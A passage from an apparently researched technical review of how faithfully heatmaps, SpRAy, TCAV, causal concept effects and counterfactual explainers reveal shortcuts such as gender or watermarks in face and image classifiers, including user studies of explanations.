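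However, the autoencoder had no access to the hair-colour classifier, so its traversal would have been the same for a classifier that ignored gender. The traversal shows that gender and hair colour are correlated in the dataset, which a count of the labels would also show. Müller and colleagues describe their method as a way to find correlations in datasets, which makes the comparison with heatmaps uneven, because a heatmap is supposed to show what one classifier uses. They also relied on earlier work for the claim that hair-colour classifiers use gender as a shortcut, and did not report how well their own classifier recognised blond men. The low worst-group accuracy of the later hair networks makes it plausible that their classifier used gender too, but the two studies trained on different selections of faces.

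The heatmaps were still of some use, because the marks on the forehead and eyes, if faithful, showed that the network used more than hair. But as with Attention-IoU, relevance near the eyes could reflect either light eyebrows or a sign of gender such as makeup. The study covers only one kind of heatmap, and the researchers judged the maps by eye while knowing which shortcut to look for. Someone without that knowledge would probably have found the shortcut even harder to identify.

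The heatmaps did better on a set of lemon photographs. For bad lemons they marked brown patches on the fruit, but for good lemons they mostly marked the background, which hinted at a shortcut. The autoencoder showed that the good lemons tended to be farther from the camera, which was probably the shortcut. To the researchers' knowledge, nobody had noticed this before. The heatmaps marked the right part of the picture, but a user would still have had to work out that distance mattered, rather than the colour or texture of the background.

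The location a heatmap marks can reveal little about a classifier. Cohen, Blankemeier and Chaudhari (2023), in *Identifying Spurious Correlations using Counterfactual Alignment*, examined classifiers for Pointy Nose and Big Nose that share a network and differ only in their final weights. On an example face, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all marked the nose for both classifiers. The maps were so similar that a user could not tell which attribute each one belonged to.

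The researchers then altered faces to lower the score of one classifier and recorded how the other responded:

$$\text{relative change} = \frac{f_1(x') - f_1(x)}{f_b(x') - f_b(x)}$$

Here $x'$ is the altered version of face $x$, $f_b$ is the classifier whose score the alteration lowers, and $f_1$ is the other classifier. Lowering the score for Pointy Nose gave an average relative change of −0.86 for Big Nose. At that rate, when the Pointy Nose score falls by 0.5, the Big Nose score rises by 0.43. Lowering the score for Big Nose gave an average relative change of −0.42 for Pointy Nose. The classifiers therefore respond in opposite directions to features in the same place.

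Some of the similarity between heatmaps for different attributes can come from ignoring signs, as with Wearing Lipstick and Male. Showing the signs would reveal that these two maps are opposed, but the user still wouldn't know whether the network responded to the width of the nose or the shape of its tip.

Cohen and colleagues also applied their measure to blond hair and gender. For an ordinary hair-colour classifier, the relative change in the score for Male was −0.05. After training that prioritised the worst-performing group, the change was 0.03, and the classifier separated blond men from non-blond women better (AUC 0.95 instead of 0.91). The value of −0.05 has the sign expected from a gender shortcut, but it is very small. The classifier may have used gender only slightly, or the alterations may have changed the hair without changing much else in the face. Although this test does not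 depend on location, it gives only weak evidence of the shortcut.

### Sorting heatmaps with SpRAy

A user who inspects heatmaps one at a time may also miss a shortcut because few images contain it. If a feature appears in 2% of the images, a random sample of 20 heatmaps has only a 33% chance of including it. The user would need about 149 heatmaps for a 95% chance. Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), which Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced in 2019, addresses this problem by sorting many heatmaps into groups that may correspond to different ways of reaching a prediction.

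SpRAy first computes a heatmap $h_i$ for every image and measures the similarity of each pair, for example with

$$s_{ij} = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert h_i - h_j\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right)$$

Identical heatmaps have a similarity of 1, and $\sigma$ controls how quickly the value falls as they become more different. A common version keeps only the similarities between near neighbours and sets the rest to zero. The similarities form a matrix $S$, and a second matrix $D$ has the row sums of $S$ on its diagonal. SpRAy then calculates

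$$L = I - D^{-1}S$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix, and takes the eigenvectors of $L$ with the smallest eigenvalues. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate for every heatmap.

Suppose two of four heatmaps mark only the mouth, the other two mark only the watermark, and the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0 between the pairs. The smallest eigenvalue of $L$ is then 0 and occurs twice. Its eigenvectors have the same value for both members of a pair, so the four heatmaps become two points, one for the mouth and one for the watermark. With real images the groups are less distinct, so the user plots the coordinates and outlines the clusters by hand or runs a clustering algorithm.

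Delzer and Bender applied SpRAy to all 1,000 images in each dataset, using a variant of LRP that can calculate relevance for the network's inner layers as well as for pixels. They used SpRAy's clusters to guess which images had the shortcut feature, then checked the guesses. The table gives counts for the rare images that break the pattern, because these show where a shortcut fails. The counts are calculated from the group sizes and percentages they report.

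| Dataset | Shortcut | Rare images found | Other images included by mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squares, symmetric | background brightness | 19 of 20 | 2 |
| Squares, asymmetric | background brightness | 9 of 10 | 0 |
| CelebA Smiling, symmetric | watermark opacity | 13 of 20 | 29 |
| CelebA Smiling, asymmetric | watermark opacity | no usable clusters | |
| CelebA Blond, both versions | gender | no usable clusters | |

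SpRAy's guesses for the symmetric smile dataset were right for 96.4% of the images. Guessing that every smiling face has a bold watermark and every other face a faint one would be right for 98%, though it would find none of the rare images. SpRAy's result is surprisingly poor given how easy the watermark is to see in individual heatmaps. Delzer and Bender point out that their watermark is present in every image and varies continuously in opacity, whereas the original demonstration of SpRAy used one that was either present or absent.

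SpRAy's clusters don't have to match the watermark groups even if the method works well, because it sorts images by their patterns of relevance. If the network uses the watermark in the same way at opacities of 0.45 and 0.55, images with those opacities should have similar heatmaps, but the answer key puts them in different groups.

SpRAy can find shortcuts that aren't confined to a small part of the image. Its result on Squares was near-perfect, even though the shortcut was in the background, which fills most of the image. In another test, half of the images of the digit 0 were red, and SpRAy separated the ones the network recognised by colour from the ones it recognised by shape. Colour and shape occupy the same pixels, so a single heatmap might not have distinguished them. Comparing many heatmaps, especially ones from inside the network, can therefore reveal more than looking at one.

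This did not work for gender. The plots for CelebA Blond often grouped the faces by background colour instead. Delzer and Bender take this as a sign that background colour happened to correlate with hair colour in their small selection of photographs. In Camelyon17, a set of microscope images, the planted shortcut was the colour cast of images from two hospitals. SpRAy instead picked out a few images with a black bar across them, all from one class.

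These clusters could be useful discoveries, because users want to learn about shortcuts that nobody planned. But the researchers had no labels for background colour, so they could not check whether the network's accuracy depended on it. The clusters may only show that the background affects the heatmaps.

### What happens when the rare groups are very small

With only ten images in a rare group, the faces may differ too much to form a cluster. Four automatic clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups, possibly because the common group was 49 times as large as the rare one. A chance feature such as the black bar can also stand out more than the planted shortcut. But group size alone cannot explain the failures, because the rare groups in Squares were just as small. The problem seems to be having few images and a complicated feature together, although no experiment varied the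 two separately.

The successful clusters also depended on knowledge that an ordinary user would not have. Delzer and Bender knew which shortcut they had planted, and they outlined the clusters by hand after trying many layers and settings. They doubt that someone unaware of the shortcut could reproduce the results. Clearer heatmaps did not reliably indicate which settings would work, since clear heatmaps on CelebA sometimes failed to produce good clusters and less attractive ones on Squares often succeeded.

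Errors in the clusters can make repairs to the network less effective. One method, RR-ClArC, uses the group labels to find how the network represents the shortcut internally, then trains the network to respond less to that pattern. It raised the smile network's average test accuracy from 51.3% to 68.7% with the true labels, but only to 57.0% with SpRAy's labels.

Another method, Group DRO, gives more weight to groups with many errors. It did slightly better with SpRAy's labels (59.6%) than with the true ones (56.3%), probably by chance in model selection. The researchers had to choose between versions of the network using a validation set with two images from each rare group, so accuracy on such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

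### Suspected and unsuspected shortcuts

A user who suspects a watermark can pick images that contain it and check whether the heatmap marks it, while one with no suspicion has to notice that something is wrong. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested these situations separately in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, so their results apply to faces only by analogy.

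They planted three signals: a small text tag like those hospitals put on X-rays, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. Each signal went with one class in the training images. To confirm that a network relied on a signal, they added it to images the network had assigned to other classes and measured how often the prediction switched to the signal's class. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time. A "normal" network had to stay below 10% for every signal and class.

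They then compared heatmaps using structural similarity, a score that is 1 for identical pictures. If a network relies on the tag, its ideal heatmap marks only the tag. The table shows three of their four heatmap methods. The fourth, SmoothGrad, gave results close to those of the plain gradient.

| Images and comparison | Gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
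| Hands with tag: spurious network and ideal map | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hands with tag: normal network and ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Hands without tag: spurious and normal network | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Dogs with tag: spurious network and ideal map | 0.71 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dogs with tag: normal network and ideal map | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Dogs without tag: spurious and normal network | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.64 |

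When the image contained the tag, the heatmaps of the spurious network, which relied on the tag, resembled the ideal "tag only" map fairly well, so they could support an existing suspicion. But the heatmaps of the normal network, which ignored the tag, often resembled it too. On the dog photographs, the plain gradient matched the "tag only" map better for the normal network (0.76) than for the spurious one (0.71). A user who saw the tag marked would have had little basis for telling which network was faulty. Clark and colleagues later found similar results for watermarks on images of cats and dogs.

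The false-alarm scores may be somewhat too high. Structural similarity compares whole images, and the ideal heatmap is blank except at the tag, so a heatmap that is nearly blank in most places can score well without marking the tag strongly.

Adebayo and colleagues reasoned that, for images without the tag, a user would notice nothing unusual if the two networks produced similar heatmaps. Guided backpropagation did produce similar heatmaps, but the other methods scored around 0.4 or lower, which counts as weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. These differences would still be of little use to someone who has no normal network for comparison. A heatmap also cannot mark a tag that is not in the image.

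Every method had difficulty revealing the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it. A heatmap could mark the background but not show that its sharpness mattered. For the same reason, heatmaps did not reveal the camera distance in the lemon photographs.

In one study, 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model before, rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier for use. Some were warned about possible spurious signals. For a network that relied on such a signal, the median rating was 3 among people who saw SmoothGrad heatmaps and 4 among people who saw no explanation, with or without the warning. Only people who were warned and saw results from TCAV, which tests a concept that the user names in advance, rejected the network, with a median rating of 2.

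Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps were ineffective because a rating of 3 is not a rejection, but the heatmaps may still have raised some doubt. Without a warning, people who saw heatmaps gave the normal network a median rating of 4 and the spurious network a 3. The spurious network's rating differed significantly from its rating without explanations. With a warning, the medians were again 4 and 3, but this difference was no longer statistically significant.

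Heatmaps have nevertheless exposed real shortcuts. Delzer and Bender cite a network that recognised horses by a copyright tag in the corner of the picture and another that recognised wolves by snow. According to Müller and colleagues, heatmaps also revealed unwanted features that networks had learned from chest X-rays. Users can therefore sometimes find a shortcut they didn't plant, but these cases don't show how often, because inspections that miss a shortcut are rarely published. The tag and the snow were also visible, separate from the animal, and easy to recognise as irrelevant once the heatmap marked them.

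For a suspected watermark on faces, the most useful test would follow Adebayo and colleagues' advice to make heatmaps for images that contain the watermark and for the class associated with it. The false alarms they found suggest comparing these heatmaps with those of a network trained without the shortcut. Gender has no such region to check, but a user can compare how well the network recognises blond hair in men and in women. A similar comparison revealed the weakness of the 2026 hair networks without any heatmap. However, this method requires gender labels, so it can only find a shortcut that someone has already thought to label.

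## Testing explanations by changing one attribute of the image

When a heatmap can't show whether a hair-colour classifier uses gender, a more direct test is to change one attribute of a face, keep everything else the same and measure how much the classifier's output changes. The result can then be used to check explanations that name attributes instead of pixels. FunnyBirds uses the same idea when it renders a bird again without its beak. A photograph of a person can't be re-rendered with different hair, so tests on faces usually rely on a generative model, a network that learns from existing images how to produce new ones.

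### The causal effect and the plain difference

Goyal, Feder and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Classifiers with Causal Concept Effect (CaCE)*, define the answer key as an average. For a classifier $f$ and an attribute $C$ that is either present (1) or absent (0), the causal concept effect is

$$\text{CaCE} = \mathbb{E}\big[f \mid do(C=1)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f \mid do(C=0)\big]$$

Here $do(C=1)$ means that someone gives every image the attribute and leaves all its other properties alone. A simpler quantity is the plain difference,

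$$\mathbb{E}\big[f \mid C=1\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[f \mid C=0\big]$$

which requires no editing. The researcher sorts existing photographs by the attribute and compares the average outputs of the two groups.

Suppose a classifier outputs 1 for every face with lipstick and 0 for every other face. In some collection of images, 80% of the blond people and 40% of the others wear lipstick. The average output is then 0.8 for blond faces and 0.4 for the rest, so the plain difference for blond hair is 0.4. Changing only the hair colour in an image leaves the lipstick and the output unchanged, so the causal effect of blond hair is 0. An explanation that gives blond hair as a reason for the classifier's decisions is therefore wrong, even though blond hair helps to predict them.

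The definition assumes that an attribute can change alone. Goyal and colleagues note that this may fail when two attributes exclude each other. For example, giving a bald person blond hair also changes the baldness attribute. "Not blond" is also ambiguous, since the hair could be black, brown or grey, and each may produce a different output. For such cases, they define the effect for a pair of values, such as blond and black.

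Because CaCE is an average, opposite effects can cancel out. If glasses raise the score for Attractive by 0.3 on half the faces and lower it by 0.3 on the other half, their average effect is 0 even though the network uses them on every face. The XOR task of *XAI-TRIS* has the same structure. Reversing one of the two shapes always changes the correct label, but in opposite directions for the two halves of the dataset.

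### How far TCAV and the plain difference stray

Goyal and colleagues used the causal effect to check the plain difference and TCAV, the 2018 method for testing named concepts. To apply TCAV, a user collects pictures that show the concept and others that don't. A linear classifier then learns to separate the two sets by the activity they cause in one of the network's inner layers, and the direction $v$ that separates them represents the concept. For each image $x$ of the class, TCAV checks whether the class score would rise if the activity $h$ moved slightly in that direction:

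$$\text{TCAV} = \text{share of images with } \nabla_h f_c(x)\cdot v > 0$$

The direction can reflect whatever usually accompanies the concept. If most blond people in the user's pictures wear lipstick, $v$ may point partly towards lipstick, and the lipstick classifier would get a high score for blond hair.

Goyal and colleagues could calculate the causal effect exactly in three synthetic datasets. Each image in the first shows a red or green bar, and the network has to tell horizontal bars from vertical ones. They recoloured each test bar, ran the network again and averaged the change in its output. In the second, each handwritten digit has a typical colour. In the third, which uses the same material as Yang and Kim's BAM, they pasted an object onto pictures of bathrooms and showers. They chose these two classes because they are easy to confuse, and the networks ignored the object when the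 classes were easier to separate.

For faces, they trained networks to classify gender on subsets of CelebA in which blond hair was more common among women than among men. No exact answer exists for faces, so they approximated one using StarGAN, a generative model that can change hair colour. The table compares the results on bars, rooms and faces.

| Images and attribute | Share with the attribute in each class | Reference effect | Plain difference | TCAV |
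|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bars, red | 60% and 40% | 0.00 | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Bars, red | 99% and 50% | 0.39 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Bars, red | 99% and 1% | 0.58 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 60% and 40% | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% and 50% | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.94 |
| Rooms, pasted object | 99% and 1% | 0.69 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Faces, blond hair | 60% and 40% | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
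| Faces, blond hair | 99% and 50% | 0.18 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Faces, blond hair | 99% and 1% | 0.52 | 0.75 | 1.00 |

The first row shows that the plain difference describes the dataset, whatever the network uses. If the two orientations are equally common, 60% of the red bars and 40% of the green ones are horizontal. An accurate network that ignores colour must then have a plain difference of 0.2, which is almost exactly the reported value.

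As the correlation grew, the networks started to use the attribute, but the plain difference was still too large. Between the weakest and the strongest correlation, its error rose from 0.21 to 0.42 on bars, from 0.10 to 0.15 on rooms, and from 0.10 to 0.23 on faces. On the coloured digits, it stayed near 0.06.

On bars, rooms and faces, TCAV was farther from the reference at the weakest correlation than at the strongest. On faces the distance fell from 0.71 to 0.48, because TCAV was already high at the weakest correlation and can't exceed 1. The comparison is somewhat unfair to TCAV, which measures how often an attribute would raise the classifier's score, not by how much. An attribute with a tiny positive influence on every image therefore gets a 1. But a user who reads the TCAV score as importance would be badly misled. In one test, 90% of the horizontal bars and 10% of the vertical ones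 were red. Colour had no effect on the network's output, but TCAV still gave it a score of 1.

Goyal and colleagues also proposed a way to estimate the causal effect when the process that produces the images can't be controlled. They trained a variational autoencoder that takes the attribute and the class as additional inputs. One version of the estimate generates pairs of new images that differ only in the attribute. The other compares a real image with a generated copy in which the attribute is reversed. With the strongest correlation, the first version was close to the exact effect for bars (0.59, against an exact value of 0.58) and for rooms (0.65, against 0.69), while the second gave only about half the exact effect (0.30 for bars and 0.35 for rooms).

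The order reversed on faces, where the second version gave 0.51, close to StarGAN's 0.52, and the first gave 0.59. The agreement between the second version and StarGAN would be stronger evidence if the two methods were more independent. Both compare real photographs with edited copies, so a bias in that procedure would affect both numbers. Both generators also learned to change hair colour from CelebA, and they may have learned to change the same other features along with it.

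Goyal and colleagues suggest two checks of the generator. Changing the class should have a large effect on the output, and changing an irrelevant attribute should have none. On the digits, their autoencoder passed both, with an effect of 0.152 out of a possible 0.2 or so for the class and 0.003 for a dummy attribute added at random. However, the dummy attribute was unrelated to everything else in the image, so the second check can't detect whether the generator also changes features correlated with the chosen attribute, which is the error that matters most on faces.

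### Images altered until the prediction changes

Counterfactual explainers work in the opposite direction. They search for a small change to the image that makes the classifier switch to another class, and leave the user to see what changed. For a classifier whose output is positive for the current class, the usual formulation is

$$\min_{\tilde x}\; d(x, \tilde x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(\tilde x) < 0 \ \text{ and } \ \tilde x \in \mathcal{M}$$

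where $d$ measures the distance between the original image $x$ and the altered one $\tilde x$, and $\mathcal{M}$ is the set of realistic images. If a face stops being "blond" when it gains a beard, the classifier may be using gender.

Researchers disagree about which change is most useful to show. In *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021) argue that most explainers produce trivial answers, such as removing the smile to explain a smile classifier. Their method, DiVE, estimates which of the generator's internal numbers influence the classifier most and prevents the search from changing them. The changes it then finds are more likely to expose a shortcut. But they can involve features that the classifier hardly relies on, because the search excludes the most influential ones.

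Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, want explainers to follow the classifier's main responses instead. They argue that the smallest realistic change may exploit a local quirk of the network and say little about its general behaviour. From a 1993 paper on expert systems they take three requirements, which they call fidelity, understandability and sufficiency, and turn them into measurements:

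- For fidelity, they train a second network to imitate the classifier, starting from different random weights, and count the share of successful changes that also flip the second network. A further score compares how often the explainer changes the dominant feature, for example the one that covers more pixels, with how often that feature really dominates.
- For understandability, they measure how sparse the change is. If $\Delta$ lists the changes in all attributes, sparsity is one minus the average size of the smaller changes divided by the largest.
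- For sufficiency, they generate two counterfactuals per image and compute $1 - \cos(\Delta_1, \Delta_2)$, which is 0 if both change the attributes in the same proportions.

They also measure whether the explanations help to repair a classifier with a known shortcut. A simulated user who knows the correct answers looks at the counterfactuals and proposes changes to the training data, and the classifier is then trained again. The gain is the share of errors that disappears on test data without the shortcut:

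$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy after} - \text{accuracy before}}{1 - \text{accuracy before}}$$

With an accuracy of 60% before the repair, a gain of 70% would bring it to 88%.

Bender and colleagues compared their explainer, SCE, with three earlier ones, ACE, DiME and FastDiME. All four use a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. SCE also searches on a smoothed imitation of the classifier, restores the original pixels wherever it can, and prevents each new counterfactual from repeating the previous change. The classifiers recognised smiles or blond hair in CelebA. In another version of the smile task, a copyright tag in the lower right corner was correlated with smiling, like the watermark that Delzer and Bender used to test heatmaps. In Square, as in Delzer and Bender's Squares, the shortcut is the brightness of the background. The table gives percentages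 for ResNet-18 networks.

| Task | Measure | ACE | DiME | FastDiME | SCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smiling | prediction flipped | 99.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 81.0 |
| Smiling | flips confirmed by second network | 98.0 | 91.0 | 78.0 | 92.6 |
| Blond | prediction flipped | 51.0 | 92.0 | 75.0 | 91.0 |
| Blond | flips confirmed by second network | 80.4 | 64.1 | 52.3 | 97.8 |
| Smiling with tag | prediction flipped | 34.0 | 88.5 | 57.5 | 94.0 |
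| Smiling with tag | flips confirmed by second network | 55.9 | 12.4 | 14.8 | 100.0 |
| Smiling with tag | gain | 37.8 | 3.0 | 8.3 | 69.6 |
| Square | prediction flipped | 3.4 | 31.9 | 24.0 | 100.0 |
| Square | flips confirmed by second network | 100.0 | 28.4 | 36.7 | 96.1 |
| Square | gain | 0.0 | 9.3 | −3.3 | 93.4 |

All four explainers worked well on ordinary smiles. With the tag, DiME still flipped 88.5% of the predictions, but the second network confirmed only about one flip in eight. Most of these flips apparently depended on the weights of one network, and the images helped little with the repair. A high flip rate alone is therefore poor evidence that an explanation is faithful. The confirmation rate can also mislead when there are few flips, as with ACE on Square.

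Some of SCE's advantage may come from the design of the tests. SCE searches on an imitation of the classifier, and the fidelity test checks whether a different imitation agrees. The gain is more independent evidence, and on the tagged smiles SCE also had the highest gain when a transformer replaced ResNet-18 (30.9%, compared with 16.0% for ACE). But the simulated user can recognise every shortcut, so the gain is closer to an upper limit on what a real user could achieve.

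Diversity mattered little for repairing the Square classifier. When Bender and colleagues switched off the mechanism that forbids repeated changes, the diversity score fell from 95.5% to 7.4%, but the gain fell only from 93.4% to 89.9%. Square has a single shortcut, so one good counterfactual may be enough to reveal it. Faces offer more ways to change a prediction. In the examples for blond hair, SCE sometimes changed the hair colour and sometimes features associated with gender. Bender and colleagues take this as a sign of the gender shortcut, which had not been obvious from heatmaps. Confirming this would require adding the same gendered features to other blond faces without changing the hair, since even slightly darker hair could contribute to the changed prediction.

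### A logistic model with known coefficients

Researchers can also test such explanations on a model simple enough to inspect directly. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) used one network to estimate the attributes of a face, then a logistic regression to predict Attractive from six of them: Blond Hair, Heavy Makeup, Bald, Mustache, Young and Male. The regression's coefficients show how each attribute affects its prediction, so the explanations can be checked against them.

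The explanation gives two probabilities for each attribute, necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the share of faces classified as attractive that would lose this label if the attribute changed. Sufficiency is the share of the remaining faces that would gain it. To estimate these probabilities, Alipour and colleagues generated 200 faces with StyleGAN2, which turns a list of numbers called the latent code into a portrait. A helper network learned to change the code to give the face the requested attribute.

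The results were in the expected directions. Male, Mustache and Bald had negative coefficients, and increasing any of them often removed a face's "attractive" label. Young and Heavy Makeup had high positive coefficients and the highest sufficiency when increased. Alipour and colleagues compare the two sets of values in bar charts but give no score for their agreement. The values are unlikely to match exactly, because the probabilities also depend on how far each edit moves the attribute and how close the faces are to the decision threshold.

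The edits are less controlled than the model because they can change attributes other than the ones requested. When training the helper network, Alipour and colleagues penalised it for getting the requested attributes wrong and for moving far from the original code, but not specifically for changing other attributes. They acknowledge that their method doesn't effectively separate the effects of different attributes. If the coefficients were 0 for Mustache and −2 for Male, an edit that added a moustache and also raised the estimate for Male by 0.5 would lower the regression's total by 1. A fall from 0.5 to −0.5, for example, would reduce the predicted probability of "attractive" from 62% to 38%. The label would change, and the moustache would appear necessary even though its coefficient is 0.

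The test is also partly circular, because the attribute network both guides the edits and supplies the inputs to the regression. If an edit raises this network's estimate for Mustache without producing a visible moustache, the test counts it as a success. The agreement with the coefficients is therefore better evidence about the calculation of the two probabilities than about whether the altered faces show the labelled attributes.

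### Generators that change several attributes at once

The same kind of leakage can affect any estimate of a causal effect that depends on a generator. In the invented lipstick example, let $q_1$ be the share of faces with lipstick after the generator has made all of them blond, and $q_0$ the share after it has made none of them blond. The measured effect of blond hair is

$$q_1 - q_0$$

If the generator does not change the lips, the two shares are equal and the result is correctly 0. If it reproduces the pattern in its training data, the shares are 0.8 and 0.4, and the supposedly causal estimate is 0.4, the same as the plain difference. A generator that carries over half of the correlation would give 0.2, and a reader could not detect the error from that number alone.

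Goyal and colleagues warn that their autoencoder may also change attributes that are correlated with the one being tested. They trained it on the classifier's own training data, and in the most extreme selection of CelebA, 99% of the women and 1% of the men had blond hair. Giving the autoencoder the gender label as a separate input should help keep gender constant. But it had no labels for makeup or eyebrow shape, so it could have changed them along with the hair.

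Checking the edits with a classifier only helps if that classifier has not learned the same correlations. Bender and colleagues measured the changes in their CelebA images with a network trained on all 40 CelebA attributes. If this network uses hair colour to predict lipstick, its lipstick score will change when only the hair has changed. If it recognises lipstick mainly by other signs of gender, it may fail to detect a real change on the lips.

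Their sparsity score also barely drops when an edit changes one extra attribute. With 40 attributes, an edit that changes only blond hair scores 1. If lipstick changes half as much as the hair, the average of the other 39 changes is 0.5/39, and the score is still 0.99. Scores on the blond task were between 0.72 and 0.79, so the outputs for the other attributes moved on average 21% to 28% as much as the one that moved most. Either the explainers changed many properties of the face, or the checking network's outputs are correlated, and the score can't distinguish the two.

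### Faces checked by people

Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, relied on people at both stages, to guide the generator and to check its output. They generated 5,000 random faces with StyleGAN2 and paid annotators to rate attributes such as gender, skin colour, hair length and age. From these ratings they calculated a direction in the generator's latent space for each attribute. Moving along the direction for shorter hair also made faces look more masculine, so they removed the overlap. For two attributes with directions $n_1$ and $n_2$ of length 1, the corrected direction is

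$$v_1 = n_1 - (n_1 \cdot n_2)\, n_2$$

If $n_1 = (0.6, 0.8)$ is the direction for hair length and $n_2 = (1, 0)$ is the direction for gender, a step along $n_1$ changes the gender score by 0.6. A step along the corrected direction, $(0, 0.8)$, leaves the gender score unchanged.

Balakrishnan and colleagues used the corrected directions to build 1,000 "transects", each a set of eight versions of one face with every combination of light or dark skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance. Annotators rated all 8,000 images again, and the researchers treated these ratings as the truth even when they differed from the attributes the generator was supposed to produce. Annotators gave about 520,000 ratings in total, including those for the first set of images. The researchers then removed unrealistic or ambiguous faces and those of children and teenagers, which left 5,335 images.

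They used the transects to test two gender classifiers, one trained on CelebA and one on FairFace, a more balanced collection. On photographs of members of parliament from Scandinavia and Africa, both made far more errors on dark-skinned women than on other groups. On the transects, skin colour had a negligible effect on the errors, while hair length, facial hair, makeup, age and gender had significant ones. The results probably conflict because hair length varied with skin colour among the parliamentarians. Very few of the light-skinned women had short hair, so the effect of short hair looked like an effect of dark skin. The classifiers did make more errors on dark-skinned women in those photographs, but skin colour was probably not the cause.

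The correction did not prevent every unintended change to the images. The generator often added a beard when it lengthened a man's hair. Annotators had rated facial hair, so the researchers could adjust for it with a regression that predicts errors from all the rated attributes. They discovered too late that the generator also tended to add earrings when it turned a dark-skinned man into a woman. Nobody had rated earrings, so the regression couldn't adjust for them. This matters for the main finding because, if the classifiers took earrings as a sign of a woman, the earrings would have reduced errors on dark-skinned women and could have hidden an effect of skin colour.

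### A three-dimensional face with one adjustable property

In *Facing Asymmetry*, Büchner, Penzel and colleagues (2024) avoided learned correlations between attributes by changing the geometry of a face directly. They wanted to know whether facial expression classifiers depend on symmetry, because these classifiers do badly on people with one-sided facial paralysis. Classifiers trained on one common dataset had an average accuracy on happy expressions of 97% for 36 healthy people and 58% for 36 patients. This comparison is confounded because the groups differed in more than symmetry and the researchers had recorded them with different cameras.

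They therefore rendered faces from a three-dimensional model in which separate numbers control identity, expression and pose. They added a symmetry parameter $s$ that scales the expression on the left side only. At $s = 1$ both sides move fully, and at $s = 0$ the left side stays neutral. Identity, texture, lighting and camera position stay the same as $s$ changes. With 200 invented people, they varied $s$ in ten steps and the strength of the expression in 90, and measured the average change in output per step of $s$.

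For all 17 classifiers and all six emotions, the average output rose with symmetry. The largest change was 3.7 percentage points per step, in one classifier's output for surprise. This adds up to roughly a third of the output scale as the face goes from a frozen left side to full symmetry. The smallest change was 0.02 points, for fear.

This method controls the image better than a generator trained on photographs, but two features of the design favour the expected result. First, Büchner and colleagues adjusted each expression until the classifier recognised it as well as possible at full symmetry, so almost any change would lower the classifier's output. Second, freezing one side reduces total movement, so a half-frozen smile is both less symmetrical and weaker. Comparing a full smile on one side ($s = 0$, full strength) with half a smile on both sides ($s = 1$, half strength) can separate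 these two effects. The rendered faces also look artificial, a limitation Büchner and colleagues acknowledge, so the size of the effect may differ on photographs.

### Automated checks in CounterFace

Human ratings and specially built face models are hard to extend to many attributes. *Counterface* (Ramesh, Hooda and colleagues, 2026) checks the edits automatically to build a dataset of 11,821 pairs of synthetic faces, covering 20 attributes in eight demographic groups. The dataset is meant for testing face recognition systems, which should match both faces in a pair to the same person, but the requirements are the same as for testing explanations. Each edit must look natural, preserve the person's identity, produce the requested attribute and leave the other attributes unchanged.

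Image editors often change attributes other than the requested one. Automated checks found a natural-looking edit with the requested attribute in 26,733 pairs, but the other attributes stayed the same in only 44% of them. Ramesh and colleagues kept only those pairs. The share of usable edits averaged 81% for blond hair and 38% for heavy makeup, so tests of blond hair may be more reliable than tests of makeup.

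The researchers checked attributes with general-purpose models that answer questions about images, such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. For each combination of attribute and group, they chose the model that agreed best with people on ten faces, and generally required at least 80% agreement. Ten faces is a small sample, and a model that is right only 60% of the time would reach 80% about one time in six. The researchers did not use a face recognition system to confirm identity, because that would have favoured pairs that such systems match easily.

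People then judged a sample of the finished dataset. At least one annotator confirmed the attributes in 84% of the accepted pairs, but a majority did so in only 63%. With about three annotators per pair, the majority is the more sensible standard, and by it more than a third of the pairs have some fault. In 95% of the pairs, a majority judged that the person's identity was unchanged. The checks cover only the 20 listed attributes, which don't include earrings, so they would have missed the fault that Balakrishnan and colleagues found in their transects.

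Such faults make some results hard to interpret. Amazon's commercial face recognition system failed to match 40% of pairs of images of the same white woman when only one image showed a thick beard, compared with 2.7% for white men. The system may rely more on the lower face for women, or the edit may have changed more than the beard, because generators are trained on few images of bearded women.

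## What people learn from explanations of faces and synthetic images

Tests of faithfulness check whether an explanation matches the classifier, but even a correct explanation can mislead the person who reads it. Suppose a network estimates age partly from the style of people's glasses, and a faithful heatmap marks the area around the eyes. Many readers would wrongly conclude that the network uses wrinkles, because they judge age that way themselves. Only studies with people can show how often this happens.

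### Task accuracy, bias detection and trust

Some user studies measure how accurately people classify images with the network's help or predict its output. Other studies plant a bias in the network and count how many people find it. Many simply ask people how much they trust the network.

These measures often give conflicting results. *How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 user studies of heatmaps and found that the heatmaps often had no effect on people's performance or harmed it. Benefits were more common when the task was about the network, such as predicting its answers, than when people had to classify the images themselves. The choice of attribution method mattered surprisingly little. Müller also cites studies in which heatmaps increased people's stated trust without improving their decisions.

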